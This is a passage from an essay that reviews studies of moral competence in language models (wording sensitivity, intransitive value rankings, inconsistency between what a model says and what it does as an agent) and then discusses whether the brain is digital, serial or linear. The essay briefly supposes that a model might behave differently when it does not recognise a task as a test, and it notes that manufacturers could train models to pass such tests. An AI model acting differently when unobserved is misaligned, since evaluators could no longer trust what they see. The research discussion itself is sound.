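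Without norms to inspect, researchers have gone back to testing behaviour, but with tests designed to show what the behaviour depends on.

### Two accounts of moral competence

In 2014 Scheutz and the psychologist Bertram Malle published a plea for morally competent robots. Scheutz's own chapter describes such robots as able to detect morally charged situations and resolve them in human-like ways, by reasoning with explicit norms and values. He admits that it is still unclear what moral competence consists of in humans, but thinks roboticists can't wait for psychologists to find out.

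Much of the recent work on language models takes the distinction between moral performance and moral competence from *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* by Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026). They define competence as producing appropriate outputs on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told his university's magazine, UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." He doesn't believe current AI systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

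Scheutz describes abilities and the kind of machinery he thinks they need, while Haas and colleagues describe a relation between a system's outputs and the facts of the case. A trained network with no readable norms could never be competent in Scheutz's sense, but it could be in theirs if the resident's confidence and the small medical risk actually led it to keep the secret. The robot with two written norms is easy to inspect but not very competent on either account. It wouldn't notice that a patient was frightened, because neither norm mentions fear.

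Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to establishing competence in a language model. One, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Its training data probably includes the standard dilemmas and what philosophers wrote about them, so it may answer the trolley problem well from memory. They therefore propose adversarial tests, which try to expose imitation with cases that won't be in that data. Their example, according to UAB Reporter, involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, a case unlikely to have a stock answer.

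Another obstacle is moral multidimensionality, which means that many considerations bear on a moral decision and their importance depends on context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A tester can change such details one at a time. If the model's verdict changes for the party but not for the day, that is positive evidence of competence. Haas and colleagues propose confirmatory tests to find such evidence, alongside adversarial tests.

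The wording and format of a question shouldn't change a model's answer either. In one cited case, models gave substantially different and even opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

Pluralism is a different kind of obstacle because testers cannot remove it by writing cleverer questions. Moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life. Where adult children customarily manage their parents' care, keeping the tablets secret from the daughter might be the wrong answer. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need a joint effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

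### When nobody points out what matters

Most existing tests make the task easy for the model. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers and found that the vast majority used ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant facts. These scenarios leave out irrelevant details, such as the weather or the furniture, and use words like "steal" that already imply wrongdoing.

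*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one with scenarios of this kind and one without the help. In both, six language models and some members of the public answered questions about twelve cases. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weight them, say why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 people per experiment then read pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five points.

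In the first experiment, which used published cases, no model did significantly worse than the human writers on any point, and four of the six did better at identifying what mattered. For the second experiment, the researchers took new cases from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. On these cases, three models did worse than the humans at identifying what mattered, and none did significantly better.

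The researchers report each model's advantage over the human writers as β, the logarithm of its odds of winning a comparison, so its probability of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−β)). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's β fell from 0.14 in the first experiment to −0.35 in the second, so its chance of beating a human answer fell from about 53 per cent to 41 per cent. DeepSeek's chat model went from 54 to 47 per cent. Both models went from slightly ahead of the human writers to behind them, but these are not large differences.

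The irrelevant facts may not have caused all of the change. The second experiment also had different human writers and cases the models couldn't have memorised. Most of its assessors lived in Britain, whereas most of those in the first lived in North America. The researchers had also selected the best human answer to each case, but used each model's first answer.

In the second experiment, the assessors rated answers by professional moral philosophers no higher than answers by the general public, which makes their ratings harder to trust. Either moral philosophers are no better than other people at picking out what matters, or online assessors can't tell when they are. If the assessors can't tell, they may have misjudged the models too. The assessors were still comparing pieces of prose, as Aharoni's judges did, and Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may have influenced them.

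### More favourable results

A cleaner test would give a model the same case with and without the irrelevant material. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 cases, most of which combined two types of moral concern, such as harm and loyalty. They added three kinds of distraction: a short emotional story before the case, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated chat beforehand. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of each version.

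The researchers compared the lists using an embedding model instead of human judges. The model turns a text into a long series of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers compared features by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point in the same direction. For each feature on one list, they took the score of its closest match on the other, then averaged these scores.

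The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the researchers concluded that the moral content had stayed largely the same. They also included a much smaller model to check that the measure could detect failure. In several conditions, that model scored close to the range for unrelated cases.

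Doing better than unrelated cases is a low standard, though. Suppose a robot lists ten relevant features of the insulin case. When the television is on, it repeats nine of them word for word but omits that the medicine is insulin. If the nearest match for the missing feature scores 0.6, the average is (9 × 1 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96. This is higher than any model's average in the study, even though the omission could kill the resident. The researchers acknowledge the opposite weakness, that a model giving the same vague list for every case would score perfectly.

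Zhu and Lazar (2026) also reach a favourable conclusion in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, which re-examines a test called MoReBench. Philosophers had written marking criteria for the test's moral dilemmas, and an automated judge checked whether each model's analysis met them. The models scored only about 63 to 75 per cent. Zhu and Lazar suspected that an analysis might leave out a consideration the model could identify, so they had models write the criteria instead. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, criteria from three leading models captured 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the content of the philosophers' criteria.

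They also thought many of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's own rules by being too specific. GPT-5.4 rewrote these and another model reviewed the changes, which affected 44 per cent of the 11,450 criteria. When the judge marked the original analyses again, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

The scores of small models suggest that both measures are lenient. The old, small Llama 3.1 8B wrote criteria that captured 86.2 per cent of the human content, more than those of the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its own analyses had scored only 53.5 per cent. Zhu and Lazar take results like this to show that even small models have the moral knowledge and need help to use it. Another explanation is that a list of sensible, general criteria will overlap with almost any other such list. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, small enough to run on a laptop, scored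 89.0 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. Because the measures hardly separate strong models from weak ones, high scores aren't good evidence that the strong models reason well.

In a sample of 100 dilemmas, the models also added 5,748 criteria that the philosophers had left out, while the philosophers included 2,542 that the models had missed. Nearly half of the models' additions were about practical wisdom or framing, such as taking actionable steps and presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The philosophers added slightly more than the models did on consequences, harm and benefit. Still, Zhu and Lazar fairly point out that nobody had asked humans to write the analyses in the original test, so a score of 60 per cent might be as good as a human's or better.

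### Choices that don't add up

Listing considerations is easier than weighing them. Suppose a robot judges that causing pain is worse than betraying a confidence, that betraying a confidence is worse than favouritism, and that favouritism is worse than causing pain. It might defend each judgement well, but no ranking of the three wrongs fits all three judgements. Judgements that fit a ranking are called transitive.

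Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether the choices of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were transitive. They asked each model which of two wrongs was worse, drawing the wrongs from seven kinds such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. They presented the 21 possible pairs of kinds at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability each model assigned to answering "1" or "2", so they didn't have to ask the same question repeatedly.

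In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices to which the model gave the higher probability all fitted a single ranking of the wrongs. Only 8 sets, six of them from GPT-5.2, met a stricter standard, which required the model to favour the higher-ranked wrong with a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair. The researchers also considered that a model might switch between several rankings, which would be reasonable if different people's values are all acceptable, but only 13 sets fitted that description.

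Wasson and colleagues call the structure partial and unstable, but it is far from random. If a coin flip decided each pair, only 7!/2²¹ of the sets of choices, or about one in 416, would fit a ranking. Some of the structure may be spurious. If the kinds of wrong always appeared in the same sequence, a model that always picked the first option would look perfectly consistent, but swapping the options would reverse its ranking. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the options changed the ranking or the way the choices departed from one. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and second from last in the other. Oh and Demberg's finding that relabelling the options can change a model's verdict points to the same kind of weakness.

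Averaging can hide all this. The following invented figures give the probability that a robot makes each judgement.

| | Pain is worse than betrayal | Betrayal is worse than favouritism | Pain is worse than favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Second set | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

The robot's choices are circular in both sets, running in opposite directions, but on average it ranks pain as worst, then betrayal, then favouritism. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each real model's choices, four of the five consistently ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier experiment had ranked the same two wrongs as worst and least bad. However, a resident gets a single answer from the robot rather than the average of twelve.

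The researchers tested the models with reasoning switched off, because their method needs the probabilities before the model has written anything. A model that reasoned first might be more consistent.

### Reworded dilemmas for agents

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) studied models acting as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In one of three simulated jobs, the model works in technical support and must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of her budget. The researchers wrote each dilemma in five wordings with the same moral content, and at five levels of seriousness. In the technical support dilemma, the extra cost rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They tested nine models 100 times on each combination.

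The models usually responded sensibly to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan 96 per cent of the time at the lowest price and 2 per cent at the highest. But they also responded to the wording. In one dilemma, with the seriousness held fixed, changing the wording shifted how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a given action by 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the largest such shift was more than 50 points.

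Libert and colleagues combine four measures into a score, each with a maximum of 1:

C = (S × M × D × P)^(1/4)

S is high if rewording makes little difference. M is high if choices move in one direction, or not at all, as the stakes rise. D is high if the model usually makes the same choice when it faces the same situation again. P is 2*c* − 1, where *c* is the proportion of correct choices in versions of the dilemma where everyone affected and everyone in charge wants the same thing. P stops a rigid machine from scoring well. A robot that never recommends the plan gets 1 for S, M and D, but it is right in only half of these versions, so P = 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 and its total score is 0.

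No model averaged more than 0.75 across the three dilemmas. Whether this counts against the models is partly debatable, because both options in the main versions were morally defensible, and a person who thinks two options are equally good could reasonably choose at random. But that can't excuse a model that nearly always chooses one option under one wording and nearly always chooses the other when the wording changes.

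### Why the results disagree

| Study | What the models did | Standard of comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues (2025) | Analysed new cases with irrelevant details | Answers by the public | Three of six models did worse at finding what mattered |
| Kilov and colleagues (2026) | Listed relevant features with and without distractions | The model's own lists | The lists stayed similar |
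| Zhu and Lazar | Wrote marking criteria | Philosophers' criteria | The three leading models captured 84 to 89 per cent |
| Wasson and colleagues | Chose the worse of two wrongs | Any consistent ranking | 36 of 60 sets fitted one, 8 of them firmly |
| Libert and colleagues | Acted in reworded dilemmas | The model's own choices | Rewording shifted choices by up to 99 points |

The favourable results come from the considerations that models list, while the worst come from the choices they make. The same model can produce both if it identifies what matters but has no settled way of weighing it. For example, a care robot might note, however the case is worded, that the resident spoke in confidence and that her daughter is worried, yet tell the daughter under one wording and keep quiet under another.

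This doesn't explain the first row, where three models did badly at finding the considerations. Newer models may be better at it. The later studies of lists mostly used models from 2026, and one of those studies had the models reason at length before answering. The studies also used different standards. A list can easily resemble the model's earlier list more than it resembles a list for an unrelated case, and still be worse than what a person would have written.

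Kilov and Lazar worked on both the discouraging study of 2025 and the encouraging one of 2026, so the disagreement is not between two camps of researchers. They now suspect that poor methods caused some of the pessimism.

### Saying and doing

None of these studies asked a model what would be right and then checked whether it did that as an agent. The closest evidence compares some of a model's statements with others. According to MINT Lab, Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about general moral values and a set of concrete cases. The models' answers were reasonably consistent within the questionnaire and within the cases, but the values they endorsed explained only 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in their judgements of the cases. The figure for humans was higher but still modest, at 17 to 38 per cent.

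Some evidence also suggests that moral judgement can guide action if engineers connect the two. MINT Lab describes an experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues in which a model of common-sense morality steered artificial agents away from bad actions. Immoral behaviour fell by 39 per cent and the agents did no worse at their tasks. But the engineers had to build that connection, and good advice from a chatbot doesn't show that anyone has built a similar connection for an agent. Kilov and colleagues likewise decline to infer competence in practice from their 2026 results, which concern reasoning about written cases.

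For a fairly simple direct test, a researcher could describe the elderly customer to a model, ask what the support agent ought to do at each price, and then put the same model in the agent's job. If its answer was that selling her the plan would be wrong, but it then sold her the plan, its moral answers would be a poor guide to its conduct. Consistency between its answers and conduct would be reassuring, but the model might behave differently if it didn't recognise the job as a test.

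### Harder to fake

All these tests still examine behaviour. In principle, Block's machine could pass them by looking up its responses, as long as its list covered every rewording and irrelevant detail. Varying the details lengthens the list the machine needs and makes faking harder, so a pass becomes better evidence.

A failure on these tests is also informative, unlike a loss in Turing's game. If rewording a dilemma reverses a machine's choice, something other than the moral facts is determining the choice, at least in that case. Passing proves much less because, as Wasson and colleagues point out, a process with no moral content could produce a perfectly consistent ranking.

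Even a failure is hard to interpret, because people's moral judgements also change with wording and order, and nobody concludes from this that people have no moral competence. Libert and colleagues allow that a model may have settled commitments obscured by its sensitivity to wording, or may have none at all, and their results can't show which is true.

As Haas and colleagues define competence, though, these tests come closer to measuring it than the original moral Turing test did. With them, a tester can check whether the robot treats insulin differently from sleeping tablets, but not why the difference matters to the robot. The sociopath who follows every rule would also treat insulin differently if the rules required it. Someone who thinks that acting morally requires caring about the patient will find these tests as inadequate as the original.

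Manufacturers can also train robots to pass the tests. Libert and colleagues advise against using their score as a training target, partly because doing so might push models towards rigid rules with explicit exceptions. If a manufacturer trains a robot on thousands of reworded dilemmas until its answers stop changing, an outsider who uses similar dilemmas can't tell whether it has learned to weigh what matters or only to recognise such dilemmas. An inspector could settle this in an afternoon for a robot with two written norms, but for one that runs on a language model she has to keep inventing new cases.

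## Whether the brain is digital, serial or linear

An inspector could not read a nurse's norms from her brain, so in that respect she is more like a language model than a robot with two written norms. Yet people often deny that brains are anything like computers, arguing that computers are digital, do one thing at a time and work linearly. Others accept the comparison and call the brain a linear or digital computer.

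A machine can be digital, serial or linear without being all three, though both sides tend to treat these properties as if they went together. A digital system works with separate states, such as 0 and 1, whereas an analog system, in the usual sense, works with quantities that vary continuously. A serial system carries out one step at a time, and a parallel system carries out many at once. A linear system's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, though in discussions of the brain "linear" often just means serial. A good audio amplifier is analog and very nearly linear. A pocket calculator's adding circuit is digital but not linear, and many of its parts work at the same time.

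### Neurons as logic

A neuron receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses, many of them on its branching fibres, the dendrites. If enough excitation builds up, the neuron sends a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along another fibre, the axon, to other neurons. Spikes are all-or-none, so a stronger stimulus doesn't produce a larger spike.

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, built a theory of the brain on this fact. They assumed that a neuron fires if a fixed number of its synapses are active within a very short period, unless an inhibitory synapse is also active. They also assumed that only delays at synapses matter and that the wiring never changes.

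Under these assumptions, each neuron represents a statement in logic. A neuron that fires when at least one of its two inputs is active represents "A or B". If it needs both inputs, it represents "A and B", and if one input excites it while the other inhibits it, it represents "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets of such neurons can express any logical combination of their inputs, as long as the combination is false when every input is silent.

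McCulloch and Pitts gave the example of an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin only for a moment, but cold if it stays there. In their net, the neuron for cold fires if the cold receptor fired in both of the last two time steps. The neuron for heat fires if the heat receptor has just fired, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. Since the net is a piece of logic, anyone can check it, much as the inspector checked the robot's eight situations. Checking it shows that the rule for heat also produces a brief feeling of warmth just after a long cold touch ends, which McCulloch and Pitts don't mention.

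They added that nets with a tape, and the means to read and write on it, can compute exactly what Turing machines can. Nets without a tape can compute less, and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, in The Brains Blog's *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, classes them as finite state automata, which also include Turing's wheel with its lever and lamp.

McCulloch and Pitts knew that their model simplified real neurons. They wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation", and they believed that a neuron's threshold varies continuously with its electrical and chemical state. They defended the model by arguing that for any net that changes in this way, there is a fictitious net with fixed wiring that behaves the same. By the end of the paper they went further and concluded that the fundamental relations in psychology are those of two-valued logic.

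According to The Brains Blog's *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, the mathematician John von Neumann borrowed the notation of the brain theorists McCulloch and Pitts for a widely read paper on computer design, and Turing was using von Neumann's version by 1946. Any resemblance between early diagrams of computers and diagrams of brains therefore comes partly from this borrowed notation.

Von Neumann returned to the comparison in *The Computer and the Brain*, unfinished lectures published in 1958, after his death. He thought the nervous system looked digital at first sight, because a nerve pulse either occurs or doesn't. But he pointed out that nerves convey the strength of a stimulus by how often they fire, and that such a code tolerates errors much better than strings of digits do. In binary, for example, 86 is 01010110. If the first 1 is misread as 0, the number becomes 22, but if a nerve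 that should fire 86 times fires 85 times, hardly anything changes. Later writers have cited the book both for the view that the brain is digital and for the view that it is more like an analog computer.

### From spikes to digits

Whether spikes are digital depends on what a digit is. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini defines a digit as a discrete state that belongs to one of finitely many types, which the system can reliably tell apart. The definition also requires that digits can be joined into a string with a clear order from first to last.

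Spikes nearly satisfy the first part, since a neuron either fires or it doesn't. The second part is much harder. Suppose someone reads a neuron's output as binary by dividing time into equal slots and writing 1 for a slot with a spike and 0 for a slot without. If the neuron fires at 1.5, 3.5 and 4.5 milliseconds, slots of one millisecond give 010110 over the first six milliseconds, which is 22 in decimal. Slots of two milliseconds give 111, which is 7. In an ordinary computer, a clock determines when each circuit reads its inputs, so there is one right way to divide the time. Nobody has found a clock in the brain that does this for neurons.

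Piccinini lists further differences. Spikes affect other neurons through their frequency and timing, which vary by degree. Spikes from different neurons can also be more or less synchronised, and the degree seems to affect how the brain works. Whether a neuron fires is partly random, and many chemical influences make firing more or less likely without switching it on or off. Some neurons send graded electrical potentials instead of spikes. In the 1990s, researchers looked for precise groups of three or four spikes that might recur like letters in a code, but the groups they found turned out to be statistical artefacts.

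A system can be digital even if its physical quantities vary continuously, as the voltage in a computer chip does. If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, 4.8 volts still counts as 1, and designers take care to make such differences harmless. In the brain, small differences in the frequency and timing of spikes appear to affect what happens next, which is stronger evidence against a digital code than continuous variation alone.

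It doesn't follow that the brain is analog. Piccinini and Bahar (2013), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, argue that it is neither, in these steps:

1. Digital computation requires strings of digits.
2. Analog computation requires continuous signals.
3. Typical neural signals are trains of spikes. Their important properties vary by degrees, so they are not strings of digits.
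4. Spike trains consist of separate, all-or-none events, so they are not continuous signals either.
5. Neural computation is therefore a kind of its own.

Piccinini and Bahar still hold that neural processes are computations in a generic sense. They object that theorists have tried to describe these processes with mathematics made for other machines.

Someone could reply that the brain might be digital at a higher level. A single spike isn't a digit, but perhaps a thousand neurons firing together count as one, just as a 1 in a computer involves many electrons. Researchers have shown in an idealised model that groups of neurons could in principle carry out any digital computation. Piccinini answers that turning physical states into digits takes a lot of engineering, including exact placement of parts, precise clocks and elaborate control systems, and that nobody has found anything like this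 in the brain. He also warns against mistaking sharp categories for digits. People see a rainbow in bands and switch abruptly from walking to running, but the underlying neural activity still seems to vary by degrees.

This is a good reason to doubt that the brain is digital throughout, though it rests on what neuroscientists have not yet found. Piccinini himself allows for exceptions. A nurse who does long division in her head follows a digital procedure, at least when described coarsely, and some of her neural activity may then come close to digital computation.

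### Maley's case for an analog brain

Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, agrees that the brain probably isn't digital, but thinks it probably is analog. He starts from a test for whether a physical thing computes. The thing must use physical properties to represent something, and must have a mechanism that responds to and changes only those properties. Changing the voltages that represent a number in a chip is part of a computation, but warming the chip with a hair dryer isn't.

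He then distinguishes digital from analog computation by how each represents numbers. To represent 86, a digital computer uses eight voltages, one for each binary digit. An analog computer can use a single voltage of 86 volts, and it represents larger numbers with larger voltages.

Maley finds this second type of representation in certain moths, whose ears help them escape from bats. The louder the bat's call, the more often a nerve from the moth's ear fires. If the nerve fires at a low rate, the moth steers away from the sound. If the rate is high, the bat is close, and the moth flies erratically or folds its wings. The rate of firing is a magnitude that represents another magnitude, the intensity of the sound, and the moth's nervous system uses the rate to select a manoeuvre.

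On this definition, analog signals needn't be continuous. The height of a pile of coins can represent how many patients are on a ward, and this representation is analog even though the pile grows one coin at a time. Spikes can therefore be separate events and still carry an analog signal, which contradicts the second step of Piccinini and Bahar's argument.

In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, on The Brains Blog, Piccinini agrees with Maley's main conclusion, given how Maley defines "analog". So their disagreement is largely about what that word means, and neither thinks that neurons typically handle strings of digits.

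Maley's definition seems to count the small Turing machine that adds a stroke to a row of strokes as analog, although Turing machines are the standard model of digital computation. The machine represents three by three strokes, which looks like one magnitude representing another. Piccinini's definition avoids this result because strokes and blanks on a tape are digits. Still, Maley's definition better captures how a moth's nerve differs from a chip.

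### A hundred steps

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the slowness of neurons to argue against serial theories of the mind. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to receive signals and respond. A person can recognise a face or a word in about half a second. If each step takes five milliseconds, there is time for

500 / 5 = 100

steps, one after another. A processor running at three billion cycles per second goes through 1.5 billion cycles in the same half-second. Programmers who want a serial machine to recognise a face usually need far more than a hundred instructions, so a brain that can do it in a hundred steps must be doing a great deal in each.

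The number of steps is a rough estimate. McCulloch and Pitts put the delay at a synapse at a little over half a millisecond, which would allow almost a thousand steps. Even that is very few, so it is safe to conclude that a great many neurons work at once, at least in fast tasks such as recognition.

Slower thinking can involve far more steps. If the nurse spends five minutes deciding whether to tell the daughter about the sleeping tablets, her brain has time for 60,000 steps of five milliseconds, and she may well consider one thing after another. Her neurons can work in parallel while she deliberates in a roughly serial way. A computer can likewise run a program one instruction at a time while thousands of its circuits switch simultaneously.

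Digital computers can process in parallel, so parallel processing in the brain doesn't show that the brain isn't a digital computer. Piccinini calls the argument from parallelism dubious, even though he denies that the brain is a digital computer. He points out that conventional digital computers are massively parallel at the level of their circuits, the level most directly comparable to networks of neurons. McCulloch and Pitts's nets are digital, and they are also parallel because all their neurons can fire in the same time step.

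A serial machine can also imitate a parallel one. Suppose a thousand artificial neurons all change state together. A program can compute their new states one at a time, as long as it keeps the old states until it has finished. Otherwise, the later neurons would respond to the new states of the earlier ones instead of the old states. When all thousand are done, the program replaces the old states with the new ones and starts the next step. The results are exactly the same, but the work takes about a thousand times as long as it would with one processor per neuron. In general, a serial machine needs roughly *p* × *T* steps to imitate *p* processors working for *T* steps.

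Simulating a brain serially would be very slow. A human brain is commonly estimated to have about 100 trillion synapses. A program that updated one billion of them per second would need 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to simulate a single five-millisecond step. A hundred steps would take nearly four months, so a care robot that worked this way might recognise a resident's face, but too late to be useful. Engineers avoid this delay by running artificial neural networks on chips that do many calculations at once.

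### What one weighted sum cannot do

A system with inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ is linear if its output is

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where each *w* is a fixed weight. Doubling all the inputs doubles the output, and the effect of one input doesn't depend on the others. Sleeping tablets and alcohol break this rule, because together they can slow a person's breathing by more than the sum of their separate effects.

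The neurons that McCulloch and Pitts described are also non-linear, because each one compares the sum of its inputs with a threshold θ and fires only if the sum is at least θ. If θ is three, for example, the neuron gives no output for one or two active inputs and fires at three.

Even with a threshold, a single weighted sum can't compute some very simple things. Suppose two nurses must be present to open the cabinet for controlled drugs. Each has a badge, and a warning light should come on when exactly one badge is in the reader. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be 1 when the first and second badges are present and 0 when they aren't. A single unit that turns on the light whenever *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is at least θ would have to meet four conditions:

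- With no badges the light is off, so 0 < θ.
- With only the first badge it is on, so *w*₁ ≥ θ.
- With only the second badge it is on, so *w*₂ ≥ θ.
- With both badges it is off, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ < θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is greater than 0, 2θ is greater than θ, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ must be greater than θ. But the last condition requires the sum to be less than θ, so no choice of weights and threshold can satisfy all four conditions.

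A drawing of the four cases as the corners of a square shows the same thing. The two cases in which the light is on are diagonally opposite. A unit of this type can only turn the light on for the cases on one side of a single straight line, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other.

Two layers are enough, though. In the first layer, one unit fires if the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 1, which makes it an "or" unit, and another fires if the sum is at least 2, which makes it an "and" unit. The second layer has one unit, which subtracts the output of "and" from the output of "or" and turns on the light if the result is at least 1.

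| First badge | Second badge | "Or" unit | "And" unit | "Or" minus "and" | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | off |

McCulloch and Pitts had already drawn the neurons needed to build this network, since the last unit is their "A and not B" neuron, with the output of the "or" unit as A and the output of the "and" unit as B.

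The thresholds in the first layer are essential. Without them, the second layer would compute a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is just another weighted sum of the original inputs, and adding more layers would not change this. Artificial neural networks, including the language models that people sometimes describe as nothing but matrix multiplication, therefore alternate weighted sums with some non-linear operation.

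Ordinary digital logic depends on non-linearity, just as controlling the warning light does. An "and" gate outputs 0 when only the first input is 1, and 0 when only the second is. A linear gate would therefore output 0 + 0 = 0 when both are 1, but an "and" gate outputs 1. (In the special arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, "exactly one" is linear, but "and" still isn't.) *Some neural networks compute, others don't* (Piccinini 2008) describes ordinary digital computers as very large networks of logic gates. The brain's non-linearity therefore doesn't show that it isn't a digital computer.

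### How deep is one neuron?

The proof about the warning light applies to units that only add their inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Real neurons can do more, because their dendrites also transform signals on the way to the cell body. A review, *Dendrites and Efficiency*, reports that calcium channels in some dendrites produce pulses that are largest when the stimulus only just reaches the threshold and smaller when it is stronger. A dendrite of this type can compute "exactly one" without help from other neurons, since one active input produces a large pulse and two produce a small one. The review also describes a 2003 study in which Poirazi and Mel needed an artificial network of at least two layers to predict the output of a single pyramidal neuron, a common cell type in the cerebral cortex.

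Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, asked how many layers a much more detailed imitation of a neuron would need. They fed a computer model of a pyramidal neuron from the fifth layer of the cortex patterns of synaptic input that varied in place and time, then trained artificial networks to reproduce its output from the same input. A network with seven layers did so accurately. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) gives the requirement as five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from Beniaguev's research centre at the Hebrew University, ELSC, gives the number of simple artificial neurons needed as around 600 to 900.

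The number of layers a network needs to match the cell depends on how close the match must be and how the network handles time, so seven is not a fixed property of the cell. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* observes that the accuracy of Beniaguev and colleagues' networks had almost stopped improving at four layers. Its researchers trained their own four-layer network, which had about 31 million adjustable values, compared with 9.2 million in the seven-layer network, mostly because it divided time more finely.

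Beniaguev and colleagues also trained their network to imitate a simulated neuron, not recordings from a living one, so it can be no better a model of a real neuron than the simulation is. A neuron that could perform complicated operations might not use this ability. The Hebrew University centre leaves the question of which of these capabilities the brain uses to future work.

The result makes it hard to treat a neuron as a logic gate. It also means that the estimate of four months for half a second of brain activity may be far too low, because the estimate allowed only one simple update per synapse. But the result doesn't support the view that neurons are too complicated for digital computers to imitate, because both the model neuron and the program Beniaguev and colleagues used to imitate it were digital.

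### Biological computationalism

Biological computationalism is a recent theory of consciousness that Milinković and Aru present in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, published in *Neuroscience & Biobehavioral Reviews*. It includes an account of how brains compute, in which the brain's physical material is part of the computation.

The blog New Savanna (2025) summarizes biological computationalism in three main parts. First, brain computation is a hybrid, with separate spikes occurring within continuous electrical and chemical fields. Second, processes at different scales, from parts of a cell up to the whole brain, depend on one another so closely that nobody can separate the algorithm from the matter that carries it out. Third, the brain's limited energy supply shapes how it learns and processes information. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism*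 quotes their claim that scale inseparability and hybrid computation are "not peripheral, but essential to the brain's mode of computation".

The first part resembles Piccinini and Bahar's view, since both hold that neural activity has discrete and graded aspects. But the conclusions are nearly opposite. Piccinini thinks that neural computation is largely independent of its medium, because spikes affect other neurons through their frequency and timing, which electronic pulses could reproduce without any of the brain's chemicals. Milinković and Aru hold that the computation depends on its substrate. An account of the theory in Research in Estonia (2026) describes a shift from looking for the right program to looking for the right kind of "computing matter".

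Even if the brain isn't digital, other materials might still be able to do what it does. Someone who agrees with Piccinini can deny that the nurse's brain is a digital computer and still expect an artificial device to carry out the same computation. Milinković and Aru would expect this only of a device with the right physical dynamics, though it needn't be made of living cells. Austin Burgess writes in The Debrief that they don't claim that consciousness requires carbon-based biology or that artificial systems can't have it.

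He also notes that the paper is purely theoretical. On the blog The NESS (2025), a critic says Milinković and Aru make a good contribution but thinks the debate is mainly about degree, because even the first computationalists accepted that biology constrains how the brain processes information. That seems fair about energy, since every physical computer has energy limits. Inseparable scales would be a more serious problem for computationalism, which usually assumes that one can describe a computation without describing the material. But to show that the scales are inseparable, researchers would have to show that simplified models of the brain fail because they leave out lower-level detail, and that adding more detail wouldn't help.

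### Being a digital computer and being imitated by one

If the brain isn't a digital computer, a digital computer may still be able to imitate it. When a small disturbance changes the voltage across a neuron's membrane, the voltage drifts back to its resting level. A simple model of this is

d*V*/d*t* = −*V*/τ

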